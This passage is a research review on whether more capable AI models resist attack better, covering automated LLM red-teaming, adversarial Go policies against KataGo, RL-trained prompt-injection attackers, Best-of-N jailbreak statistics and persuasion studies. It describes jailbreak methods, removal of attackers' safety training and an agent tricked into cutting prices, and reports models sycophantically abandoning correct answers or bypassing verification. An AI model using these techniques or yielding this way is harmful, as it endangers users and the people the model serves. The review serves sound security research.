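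Attackers can also turn one of these advantages into another. Carol might notice which companies paid, work out why, and sell what she learned to someone like Bob. To test whether capability itself matters, researchers have to give more and less capable attackers the same knowledge and the same number of tries.

### Six hundred pairs of models

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues came close to doing this in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025). (Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) They had 22 freely available models attack 29 targets, including commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs. The attackers had the same instructions and up to 25 tries at each harmful request.

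The researchers used four automated jailbreak methods that imitate what people do. In two, the attacker rewrites its request after seeing the target's reply. The third draws on a list of persuasion strategies, and the fourth leads the target towards the harmful request over several turns. The researchers measured the attack success rate as the share of 50 requests on which at least one try worked, and used the best of the four methods for each attacker-target pair.

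Models with safety training often refuse to attack other models. Panfilov's team therefore first undid the attackers' safety training by training them further on about 1,500 harmful examples. This changed their scores on MMLU-Pro, the exam-style benchmark, by at most four percentage points.

More capable attackers succeeded more often. The rank correlation between attackers' MMLU-Pro scores and their average success was above 0.84. Success tracked scores in social sciences such as psychology more closely than scores in mathematics and science, which may mean that good attackers use some of the same skills as human con artists. More capable targets were also harder to break. The highest success rate against a target fell gradually as the target's score approached the strongest attacker's score of about 62%, then quickly once the target's score exceeded it.

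Each attacker worked with a judge, a model that scored the target's replies and picked the most promising request. A more capable judge helped when only that request counted, but made almost no difference when all 25 tries counted, so extra tries made up for a weaker judge.

### A formula for the gap

Panfilov and colleagues put scores on a logit scale to predict success. The logit of a share p is log(p / (1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds. A model that answers 80% of questions correctly has odds of 4 to 1 and a logit of 1.39. A score of 50% has a logit of zero. On this scale, a rise from 95% to 99% is much larger than a rise from 60% to 64% because it removes four fifths of the remaining errors.

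They define the capability gap as the difference between the two logits, and fit a straight line to the logit of the success rate:

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

These two numbers describe the median line across the targets, excluding four that did not fit. Panfilov and colleagues then applied the line to a human attacker with an assumed score of 89.8%. Against a target that scores 95%, the gap is 2.18 − 2.94, or about −0.77. The logit of the success rate is then about −2.12, which corresponds to 11%.

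| Target's score | Gap | Predicted success of the human attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 89.8% | 0 | 31% |
| 95% | −0.77 | 11% |
| 99% | −2.42 | 0.7% |

An attacker only as capable as the target would still succeed on nearly a third of the requests. To succeed on half, it would need a modest lead, such as a score of 86% against the target's 80%. Even on this formula, an attacker does not have to be more capable than its target, although being more capable helps a great deal.

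The formula also implies that a model can become easier to exploit without changing. Suppose a company's model scores 80%, and the best attacker anyone can download scores 62%. The predicted success rate is 9%. If someone then releases a free model that scores 85%, the predicted rate rises to 45%. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend that companies test their existing systems again whenever a much stronger free model comes out.

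### How far to trust the forecast

No people took part in the study. Panfilov and colleagues extrapolated the figures for the human attacker from automated methods, assuming that these represent what people would do. They acknowledge that a person who discovers a trick on one request can use it on the next, whereas their automated attackers started afresh each time.

Small differences in score near the top of the scale also change the predicted success rate considerably. A few badly written exam questions could shift a score by two percentage points, and if the most capable target in the table deserved 97% instead of 99%, the predicted success rate would be 4.6% instead of 0.7%.

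A larger problem is that the slope of 1.73 measures only how much a better attacker gains. The researchers fitted a separate line for each target, using all the models that attacked it, so only the attacker changes within each line. But the forecast holds the attacker fixed and changes the target, so it assumes that a higher score protects a target as much as it helps an attacker.

Some of the results support this assumption. When the researchers plotted success against the capability gap, the lines for three families of targets (Qwen 2.5, Mistral and Vicuna) were similar. The line for Qwen 2.5 also came close to the success rates against OpenAI's and Google's reasoning models, which the researchers had not used to fit it. But, as in AISI's comparison of commercial models, better safety training may account for part of the pattern. The researchers did not give every target the same safety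 training, because that would have been too expensive and unlike how companies train their models.

The four targets that did not fit the line, the three Llama 2 models and the smallest Llama 3, were much harder to break than their scores predicted. They show how much safety training can matter. Llama 2 models are known for refusing even some harmless requests, and the small Llama 3 model seems to have had adversarial training. Leaving these four out is reasonable when looking for a typical trend, but they are also the clearest cases of weak models resisting much stronger attackers. Meta's later models returned to the ordinary trend even though they were more capable.

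The success rates depend on which requests the attackers make. When the researchers repeated one of the attacks with a different set of harmful requests, every attacker succeeded more often, although the more capable ones still did best. The 31% is therefore not a general success rate for equally matched attackers and targets.

### Comparing models by size

Nathanson, Matuszek and Williams (2026), in *Scaling Patterns in Adversarial Alignment*, looked for a similar effect using parameter count instead of a benchmark. They ran more than 6,000 conversations of up to five turns in which one model tried to get another to produce something harmful. The models had between 0.6 billion and 120 billion parameters. Three other models rated the harm in each conversation from 1 to 5.

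Average harm rose with the logarithm of the ratio of the attacker's size to the target's. The correlation was 0.51, so the size ratio accounted for about a quarter of the variation in average harm between pairs.

However, a correlation like this could arise even if the target's size made no difference. If larger attackers always did more harm, whatever they attacked, harm would still rise with the ratio, because larger attackers also have larger ratios on average. Average harm varied more between attackers (a variance of 0.180) than between targets (0.097), which suggests that the choice of attacker mattered more.

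Some of that variation came from the attackers' willingness to take part. Unlike Panfilov's team, Nathanson and colleagues left the attackers' safety training in place. Llama 3.1 8B refused 59% of the time, and Qwen 2.5 72B 0.3%. The researchers removed the conversations in which attackers refused, which left 4,684. But a model that often refuses may also hold back when it does take part, and that would look much like a lack of ability. Nathanson and colleagues claim only a correlation.

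Both studies are good evidence that a more capable model is a better attacker when the method and the number of tries stay the same, but weaker evidence that the target's own capability protects it.

### A weak player that beats KataGo

The clearest case of an attacker beating a far more capable target is in Go, a game in which players take turns placing stones on a board and capture groups of their opponent's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the program in Gleave and McLean's example, looks ahead before each move. Researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of possible continuations the program examines. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

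Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, let KataGo look ahead much further than the attacker, which used only 600 visits per move:

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Looking ahead protected KataGo somewhat, much as longer reasoning protected OpenAI's models. But KataGo still lost most of its games with 10 million visits per move, which takes over an hour even on an expensive home computer.

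The attacker plays ordinary Go so badly that it loses to human amateurs. It wins by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones, which the attacker then captures. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detects its mistake only one move before the capture.

The attacker learned this trick through an enormous number of tries. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could also check how the copy would respond to any position. An untrained attacker would lose every game against KataGo at full strength and learn little, so the researchers started it against early, weak versions and gave it stronger ones as it improved.

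Once the attacker had found the weakness, people could use it too. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied records of the attacker's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He won even after giving the program a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Other people have since used the trick against several other strong Go programs.

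The attacking program did much worse against two other superhuman programs, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo without further training. The researcher who learned the trick also beat Leela Zero. He presumably understood why the trick worked and could adjust when an opponent made unfamiliar moves. So general ability still helped him use the weakness, even though he was far weaker than the program he was exploiting.

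### Defending a Go program

KataGo's developers tried to fix the weakness in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions in which the trap was already under way. The original attacker lost all 50 of its games against a later version of KataGo using only 32 visits of search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved program. The retrained attacker won 47% of 400 games, even with KataGo at 4,096 visits, by using a slightly different form of the same trap.

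In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence again after KataGo had received more than twice as much of the special training. They also tried two defences of their own. In one, an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the network's design.

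They trained new attackers against every defended program:

| Defence | Program's visits per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on trap positions (December 2023) | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on trap positions (May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, final-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
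| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91% came from a new trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and the rules then forbid the reply it needs. The other attackers all used variations on the ring. A human player can deal with all these variations in much the same way, but the programs did not learn to.

The defences still made some difference. The separately trained attacker that won 81% of its games won only 4% when the defended program used 4,096 visits. The attackers that did better at high visits still won less often than the original attacker had against the undefended KataGo. FAR.AI's website *Adversarial policies in Go* rates the vision transformer just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits, so it is not quite a test of superhuman skill.

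Tseng and colleagues found it easy to defend a program against any attack that stays the same. But an attacker that could keep learning always found a new attack that worked, often with a small fraction of the computing power used to train the defender. No later published defence seems to have done better.

Go may be unusually favourable to the attacker in one respect, because the target doesn't change while the attacker plays against it repeatedly. A chatbot company can change its model or ban users who keep attacking it. But anyone can practise on their own copy of a freely available language model without the developer noticing, as the attackers in Go did with KataGo.

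### Training a model to attack

Panfilov and colleagues foresaw that a gap in MMLU-Pro scores would mean much less if someone could train a weak model to be a strong attacker. In *David vs. Goliath* (2026), a model given only advice on attack strategies succeeded 1.7% of the time on a set of extremely difficult tasks. After reinforcement learning, it succeeded 67.0% of the time. An exam-style benchmark would probably not reveal this improvement.

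OpenAI compared general capability and skill at attacking more directly. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, to write prompt injections. They used about as much computing power as OpenAI had recently used for the reinforcement learning of a whole GPT-5 model. They trained the resulting model, GPT-Red, against a range of defending models that were learning at the same time, so it had to keep finding new attacks.

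They compared the attackers on scenarios from a public competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. When GPT-5.5 wrote one attack without access to the target, it did about as well as the human competitors. It did better when it could test its drafts on the target first, and GPT-Red did best by a wide margin. In another test, GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red tried to steal data from a coding assistant in ten situations. They made similar progress on the easier ones, but GPT-Red kept making progress after GPT-5.5 got stuck. Because GPT-Red started as GPT-5.5, its advantage must come mainly from learning to attack, not from greater general capability.

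GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it posed as a trusted administrator and got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents.

Some of what these attackers learn is specific to the targets they practise on. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) reports that an attacker trained against a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 90.94% on that target but only 42.05% on others. An attacker trained against a model with stronger safeguards learned more general skills, and its average fell only from 80.08% on that model to 71.95% on others. Attacks that an early version of GPT-Red found against one model also did not always work on eight others. Such an attacker is somewhat like a fraudster who knows one company's procedures very well.

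General capability still helps a trained attacker. *MJ* (2026) gave two generations of Qwen models the same training. The newer one reached success rates of 97–98% and the older one 93–94%, and the newer one also did better against targets that neither had practised on.

A large enough capability gap can prevent an attacker from learning. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that attackers trained by two earlier reinforcement-learning methods never succeeded against leading models, so they got no reward to learn from. These failures are some of the best evidence that relative capability matters, because more tries would not have helped unless one of them worked. Wang's team had avoided the same problem in Go by starting with weaker opponents.

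### When a weak attacker is enough

A weak attacker can succeed if someone else has already found a weakness and the target still has it. How much skill the attacker needs depends on how hard the weakness is to exploit. Trapping KataGo takes real skill at Go, since the player has to steer the game towards the ring, but pasting in text that works on every copy of a language model takes almost no skill.

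Weak attackers who have to find the weakness themselves need to be able to try again easily and to learn from their failures. Wallace and colleagues found that, with the same number of tries, an attacker did better when it could read the target's response and revise its attack each time than when it made every try separately. Similarly, a burglar who hears a lock click after each correct digit will open it much sooner than one who hears nothing until the whole code is right. A developer can therefore make a weak attacker's task harder by limiting tries or by revealing less about why a try failed.

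Without a known weakness or the chance to practise, an attacker has to improvise, as Alice did with the accountant. The results from Panfilov's 600 pairs apply best to this kind of attack, and a more capable target may well be safer from it. But once a capable attacker finds and publishes a trick, less capable people can use it until the developer fixes it. During that time, being more capable than most of its attackers gives the target little protection.

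## Average susceptibility in people and worst-case security for AI

Most of the psychological studies, such as the experiments on headlines that Sultan and colleagues pooled, measured average-case performance, or how people do on typical inputs. They gave many people the same material and reported an average. Someone attacking a deployed model tries many inputs on one target until something works, looking for the worst case, the most damaging input that anyone can find.

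A system can perform well on average and still fail badly in the worst case. Suppose two models approve invoices. Model A wrongly approves 1 in 100 fraudulent invoices, with no predictable pattern. Model B wrongly approves only 1 in 10,000, but it approves any invoice with a certain phrase in the notes. Model B is better on average but much easier to exploit once a fraudster learns the phrase. Similarly, the Go program KataGo beat almost anyone at ordinary Go but lost to weak players who knew a certain trap.

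### Five thousand clerks, or one model

Suppose a firm employs 5,000 clerks, and a crude fraudulent email has a 1 in 1,000 chance of deceiving each of them into paying. If a fraudster emails them all, about five will probably pay, and the chance that at least one pays is 1 − 0.999^5000, or about 99.3%. The same calculation applies to one model that an attacker tries to deceive 5,000 times, if each try has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of success. A low average success rate therefore doesn't protect the firm or the model from an attacker who can try many times.

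A fraudulent email may have deceived one clerk because she was tired or happened to be expecting an invoice, so the fraudster can't assume that it will work on her colleagues. But if the firm has replaced its clerks with copies of one model, an input that deceives one copy has a good chance of deceiving the others, because they are identical. The fraudster has to find such an input only once and can then reuse it until someone blocks it.

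An input that worked once may fail when reused, because models usually choose their words partly at random. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) found in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* that successful inputs produced a harmful answer only about 20% of the time when sent again. That is still far more often than 1 in 1,000. An attacker who sent such an input to ten copies of the model would succeed at least once about 89% of the time.

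Greater capability might lower average susceptibility without stopping this kind of attack. If it cut the chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, at least one of 5,000 tries would succeed 39% of the time, and 50,000 tries would bring that figure back to 99.3%. Needing ten times as many tries might deter a person typing by hand, but it would matter much less to someone using a program, unless the developer limited the number of tries.

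### When some requests never work

The 99.3% figure holds only if every try has the same chance of success. A model may comply readily with some harmful requests and never with others. Suppose two more models each face 100 harmful requests. Model C has a 0.1% chance of complying with each request on every try. Model D has a 1% chance of complying with ten of them and never complies with the other 90. Both comply 0.1% of the time on average, so a test that tried each request once could hardly distinguish them. After 5,000 tries at every request, an attacker would get about 99 answers from Model C and only ten from Model D.

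Hughes's team measured how success grows with the number of tries. They sent each of 159 harmful requests to a model up to 10,000 times, with small random changes each time, and counted the share that worked at least once. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.6% of the requests worked when sent once without changes, but with the random changes, 41% worked within 100 tries and 78% within 10,000. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, the share rose from 0% on a single unchanged try to 50% within 10,000 changed ones. Both were leading models in 2024.

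The success rate roughly followed a power law:

−log(success rate) = a × N^(−b)

N is the number of tries, and the researchers fitted the constants a and b for each model. A curve through the two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a b of about 0.28, so the left-hand side roughly halves with every tenfold increase in tries. The curve gives a success rate of 62% after 1,000 tries and would give 88% after 100,000. When Hughes and colleagues used the first 1,000 tries to predict the success rate of text attacks after 10,000, their predictions were off by an average of 4.4 percentage points.

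This growth is surprisingly slow. If each try at a request has a chance p of working, the chance that k tries all fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed this pattern for individual requests in Hughes's data. The average success rate across all requests rises more slowly because the easy requests soon work, and the rest have only a tiny chance on each try.

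They also proved that a power law of this kind requires a particular spread of difficulty. When p is small, the density of requests with chance p must be proportional to p^(b−1). If b is 0.28, requests become more concentrated as p approaches zero. Llama 3 8B had no such concentration of very difficult requests. Every request worked on it within the permitted number of tries, and its success rate rose faster than a power law.

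If the power law held for any number of tries, every request would eventually work. Hughes and colleagues raise this possibility but say it needs testing with many more tries. A request that works once in a million tries would succeed within 10,000 tries only about 1% of the time, so even a test that long would rarely distinguish it from a request that never works. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports that many requests never worked in 100 tries, although the overall success rate was still rising at that point. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that success follows a clean power law. So it is unclear whether the success rate levels off below 100%, but it can keep rising long after the first few tries.

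More tries also give a grader more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly marks 1 in 1,000 harmless answers as harmful, 5,000 tries will almost certainly produce a false success. In an example from *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating unchanged requests seemed to succeed 100% of the time when the check looked only for refusal phrases. The rate fell to 50% under a stricter check with a language model and to 42% in an informal review by hand. Hughes's team read every answer their grader marked as harmful, so this problem should affect their results much less.

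### Training a program to steer people

Nobody can try 10,000 messages on one person and erase their memory after each. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, got around this by training a small neural network to predict the choices people make in a simple game. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second program, the adversary, to steer the network's choices, and tested the adversary on new people.

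In one game, people chose repeatedly between two squares and earned a cent whenever their choice paid out. The adversary tried to make them prefer one square by deciding, before each choice, which squares would pay. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game, and it could not lie about the result. The 157 participants chose the favoured square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards. The adversary had learned to put rewards on that square when people were likely to choose it, and to use up the other square's rewards when people were likely to miss them.

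The second game tested attention. People had to press a key for a common shape and hold back for a rare one. The adversary controlled only the timing of the rare shapes and could not see how anyone responded. It raised the average number of mistakes in 350 trials from 9.5 to 11.7.

In the third experiment, a person could invest up to 20 units of money in each of ten rounds. The experimenters tripled the investment and gave it to the adversary, which decided how much to pay back. An adversary trained to maximize its own earnings made significantly more than a program that repaid at random. Although nobody had told it to, it repaid generously in the early rounds to win people's trust, then sharply cut the repayments.

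Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, achieved a similar result without training an adversary. They entered a competition in which algorithms tried to steer 3,521 people in the same kind of two-choice game. Their algorithm relied on people's liking for regularity. It rewarded the favoured option at regular intervals, which gradually lengthened, and broke the pattern when people tried the other option. People chose the favoured option 69.8% of the time, which was the best result in the competition and a large effect by the usual standards of psychology (1.16 standard deviations).

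The preference also cost people money. Among people who faced this algorithm, those who divided their choices fairly evenly found 28 rewards on average, while the others found 24.6.

These opponents had far less freedom than a con artist, who can lie, flatter and threaten. Their effect still suggests that people are easier to steer than experiments with fixed material indicate. But the participants had little money at stake, at most 50 cents in the two-choice games and a few dollars in the investment game, so they may have been less careful than people guarding their savings. The 70% figure is also an average, and the opponents hardly influenced some participants. The experiments show how far an optimized opponent can push people in general, but not whether intelligent people resist it better.

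### Images altered to fool networks

*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) also tested whether images designed to fool machines affect people. The researchers altered photographs so that ten image-recognition networks would misclassify them, for example by mistaking a cat for a dog. The changes were visible but small enough that a person with plenty of time would still recognize the animal. The researchers showed the images to 38 people for about 63 milliseconds each and asked them to choose between two answers.

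Of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on the altered images than on the originals. The alterations might only have made the pictures harder to see, so the researchers also added the same alterations upside down. Of the 35 people, 22 were less accurate when the alterations were the right way up than when they were upside down.

In another test, people had to choose between two wrong answers. For example, they might see an aeroplane, altered to make a neural network more likely to label it a dog, and have to call it a cat or a dog. They chose the answer the alteration favoured more often than chance.

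People with unlimited time generally saw through the alterations. Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations. The brain may be more robust when it has time to use connections that the networks lacked, or people may remain highly vulnerable, but to different images from the ones that fool these networks. The researchers could calculate how changing each pixel would affect a network's answer, but nobody can do this for a brain. The images they showed people were optimized to fool networks, so the result doesn't show how people would fare against images optimized to fool people.

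A later study, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, also found that altered images sway people's judgements but affect machines far more. Such comparisons depend on how researchers ask the question. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* points out that many networks choose from 1,000 categories, whereas people in experiments usually choose from a few. Someone who has to choose between "cat" and "dog" may pick "dog" without believing the picture shows one.

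### AI persuaders against expert humans

Conversation is closer to ordinary manipulation, because a persuader can adapt to each reply. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with human persuaders in four experiments on 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted about a neutral topic.

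| Persuader | Average effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had paid time to prepare, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. Even so, the researchers estimated that none of the human persuaders was as effective as the AI.

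Much of the AI's advantage seems to have come from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

In the fourth experiment, people could donate some of a £1 bonus to a charity. Those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more than those who had a neutral conversation. Professional canvassers from a firm that had previously raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence.

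The effects faded. Among people the researchers contacted again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also didn't detect any effect on a new donation after about four and a half months.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether 14 characteristics of the listeners changed the AI's lead over human persuaders. Only initial opinion and knowledge of the issue clearly did. The lead was 7.0 points among less knowledgeable people and 5.4 among more knowledgeable ones, so knowledge seems to have given a little protection against the AI's extra persuasiveness. But knowing about an issue is different from being intelligent, and the AI's smaller lead does not necessarily mean that more knowledgeable people were harder to persuade overall.

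People may have good reason to change their minds after hearing new facts, so persuading them is not always exploiting them. But people in these experiments were poor at telling when claims were inaccurate, and a dishonest persuader could probably have exploited that. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people's suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

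Even these results are not a worst case. The AI used a general strategy that had worked in earlier research, and it spoke with most people only once about a given issue. It could not start again with the same person after finding out which argument failed, whereas someone attacking a chatbot can often open a new conversation in which the chatbot has no memory of the last one.

### What averages imply for AI

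Suppose psychologists had found a strong link between intelligence and resistance, with very intelligent people falling for only 1 fraudulent email in 1,000. This would be good evidence that ability lowers average susceptibility, but it would not show that an equally capable model was secure. An attacker could keep trying until an email worked and then send it to every copy of the model. For this reason, even the encouraging results on false news are weak evidence that capability will make models safe to deploy.

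High average susceptibility is more informative than low average susceptibility about the worst-case security of the same target. The worst case is never better than the average, so if people often fall for a crude trick, they are not secure against an attacker who knows it. But a model may not fall for the same trick, because it may never have learned the habit that makes the trick work on people.

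Dezfouli and colleagues found some direct evidence of this in their game with two squares. They trained one adversary to steer a model that imitates people and another to steer Q-learning, a simple algorithm that learns which actions lead to rewards. Both targets were easy to exploit, but mostly in different ways. In simulations, each adversary got its own target to choose the favoured square more than 70% of the time. When the researchers swapped the targets, the adversary trained on the model of people got Q-learning to choose that square only 55.2% of the time, and the adversary trained on Q-learning got the model of people to choose it 58.1% of the time.

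Identical copies can also help the defender. A bank that discovers a new telephone fraud has to warn each of its employees, and some will forget. A developer who trains a model to resist the same fraud can give the improved version to every user at once. The model could then resist a trick that fools most people better than they do, but still be vulnerable to an odd input that no person would fall for.

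## Differences between people and trained models

The third premise of the argument from human evidence is that language models resemble people in the respects that matter, so that whatever stops intelligence from reliably protecting people also stops capability from doing the same for models. One obvious difference is that a developer can correct every copy of a model at once. Some of the other differences make capability more likely to protect models than the human studies suggest, and others make it less likely.

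### The narrow range of human ability

Most of the human studies compared adults with other adults, and many compared students with other students. On a typical intelligence test, about 95% of adults score between 70 and 130. Models vary much more in how developers build them. The models that Nathanson and colleagues tested against each other differed 200-fold in size, and the computation used in training can differ even more.

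A correlation looks weaker in a group whose members differ little in one of the two traits. Suppose ability and resistance to fraud correlate at 0.7 among all the applicants for a job, and the employer hires people of such similar ability that scores vary only 30% as much among the staff. Tiredness, luck and past experience of fraud still vary as much as before, so ability accounts for less of the difference between one employee and another. If u is the spread of ability among the staff as a share of the spread among the applicants, the new correlation is:

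r(staff) = r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r at 0.7 and u at 0.3, the correlation among the staff is 0.21 / 0.744, or about 0.28. A researcher who tested only the staff might conclude that ability hardly mattered, even though each extra point of ability protects staff as much as applicants.

The formula also implies that a correlation of 0.1 among adults would rise to about 0.71 in a group whose ability varied ten times as much. This is one of the best reasons to doubt the analogy, because the first premise could be true of people even if a very large increase in capability made models much harder to exploit.

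But the formula assumes that the relationship stays linear outside the tested range, and McGuire's model of persuasion shows how it might not. If a bias is uncorrelated with intelligence, as myside bias may be, neither this formula nor the correction for unreliable tests can produce a correlation. And nobody knows how many points on a human intelligence test a 200-fold increase in parameters corresponds to, or whether the comparison is meaningful.

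Studies of models can have too narrow a range as well. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) gave six leading models three kinds of task: finding a safe download among websites that included real malware, choosing the best second-hand offer without picking a scam, and choosing the code change that fixed a security flaw. Another model, GPT-5, advised them. When it deliberately gave bad advice, their average success rate fell from about 71% to about 31%.

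Success without advice correlated at only 0.28 with success under bad advice, and Robinson and colleagues conclude that skill and vigilance are largely separate. However, all six models averaged between 67% and 74% without advice, so they hardly differed in overall skill. The correlation also comes from only 18 combinations of model and task type, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from slightly negative to about 0.66.

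### How children learn to distrust

Studies of children cover a wider range of ability, since a ten-year-old can reason in ways that a three-year-old cannot. *The pragmatic role of trust in young children's interpretation of unfamiliar signals* describes an experiment by Couillard and Woodward in which children looked for a sticker under one of two bowls while an adult indicated the empty one. Over ten rounds, three-year-olds were more likely to keep looking under the empty bowl if the adult pointed at it than if she put a marker on it. Jaswal and co-authors similarly found that children who saw a misleading arrow quickly learned to look elsewhere, but those who heard a false claim kept going to the wrong place.

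Young children become harder to mislead as they get older. From about the age of four, they prefer to learn from someone who has named familiar objects correctly, according to *Retrospective inferences in selective trust*. In *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, Brosseau-Liard, Cassels and Birch (2014) had 96 four- and five-year-olds choose between a confident speaker who had been wrong and a hesitant one who had been right. The older the children were, the more they favoured the accurate speaker. Around five, children also start to distrust people whose interests oppose their own, such as opponents in a game.

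This counts against the first premise if "general capability" includes the difference between a small child and an older one. But children gain experience as they gain ability. *Epistemology for Beginners* connects the change at around five to a better grasp of false beliefs and a growing ability to lie. It also connects the change to the time children start spending with other children, who are more likely than parents to deceive them in harmful ways. Children may not need to learn to lie before they become distrustful, because *Hai||om children mistrust, but do not deceive, peers with opposing self-interests* found that children from a Namibian people distrusted such peers without deceiving them. If experience with other children explains most of the change, the protection children gain as they grow up is more like a targeted defence than a gain in general capability.

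Older children still rely on rules that a manipulator could exploit. *The Quantity-Competence Presumption* (Bernard, Depierreux and Mascaro, 2026) tested 225 children aged 4 to 11 with one speaker who made empty statements, such as "a dibleur is a dibleur", and another who made informative ones, such as "a dibleur is a bird". The children preferred to learn from the informative speaker, although they did not know whether she was right. They switched only when her claims were clearly wrong.

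Larger training runs increase ability and experience together too, because the extra text that makes a model more capable also includes more about fraud. Developers can test which matters more by varying a model's size while keeping its training text the same, whereas psychologists cannot raise a child without playmates to find out.

### What pulls people and models off course

Kahan and colleagues attribute political bias to group loyalty. Group loyalty is a poor reason to expect models to rationalize like people, because a language model has no social position to protect. The ten models that Pate and colleagues tested without a persona also did not respond to party cues as people do.

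A prompt can give a model an identity. *Bias Runs Deep* (2023) reports that a model's scores on reasoning problems dropped by 33% on average when it answered as a physically disabled person instead of an able-bodied one, although the persona had little to do with the problems. People usually take years to form loyalties, but someone who controls part of a model's input may be able to give the model new ones in a single sentence.

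Training also makes models tend to follow instructions and please users, and either tendency can interfere with judging whether a user is right. In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) tried to separate how readily a model gives in from how well it distinguishes good corrections from bad ones. For each of seven models, they selected questions that the model answered consistently, some correctly and some incorrectly. A simulated user then pushed for a different answer, which was correct whenever the model's answer had been wrong.

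On d′, the measure of discrimination used in the headline studies, two GPT-6 models scored between 1.5 and 1.8, while DeepSeek-V3.2 and three Ministral models scored below 0.9. For a model with no general lean towards giving in or holding out, a score of 1.6 means accepting about 79% of correct challenges and 21% of incorrect ones. Llama 3.3 70B gave in at least 96% of the time whether the user was right or wrong, so it had no meaningful score. It gave up correct answers more often than the smallest Ministral model, which is much smaller at 3 billion parameters.

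Five of the seven models gave in more readily when the user cited a textbook the models could not consult. More forceful wording did little to increase agreement, and it made the GPT-6 models less likely to agree.

Models that gave up correct answers did not necessarily break rules. In a second experiment, the same models worked as customer-support agents that were allowed to change an account's email address only after the system had verified the user. Five of them, including Llama, never made the change without valid verification in 960 conversations each. Ministral 3B did so 58 times, including 45 times after the user claimed to have authority. A model's tendency to agree with users seems to matter less when it has a clear rule to follow. Longer reasoning also helped most with such rules in OpenAI's tests.

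Robinson's team found that models often followed bad advice, even though the same models rated it as harmful on average when asked. On a scale from −1 (harmful) to 1 (ideal), they gave the action that the adviser had suggested an average rating of −0.47 when the advice was bad and 0.54 when it was good. Being asked for a rating may itself have made the models more careful, so the ratings don't prove that they had noticed the problem in the original task. Robinson and colleagues suspect that rewards for satisfying users taught the models to trust too easily, but they did not test this.

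This resembles the gap in people between having a capacity and being disposed to use it, so it supports the third premise. But the cause is different. If the problem comes from how developers reward models, a developer may be able to reduce it without making a model more capable, or may make it worse while improving everything else.

### Retraining, memory and inspection

Most people learn about fraud from a few bad experiences and some warnings. Adversarial training can draw on thousands of attacks across all copies of a model. Such training could make the next version far harder to exploit than any person. But it is a targeted defence, so it doesn't contradict the argument's conclusion.

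Between rounds of training, a model may learn less than the three-year-olds who stopped following the arrow. A chatbot that keeps no memory between conversations cannot know that the same user lied to it an hour ago. A model also can't always get outside help. An accountant who gets a strange invoice can phone the supplier, but the models in Basta's first experiment had no way to look up the textbook. Basta and colleagues suggest giving models ways to verify users' claims. A more capable model would probably make better use of such tools, so capability might help more in a real office than in an experiment without them.

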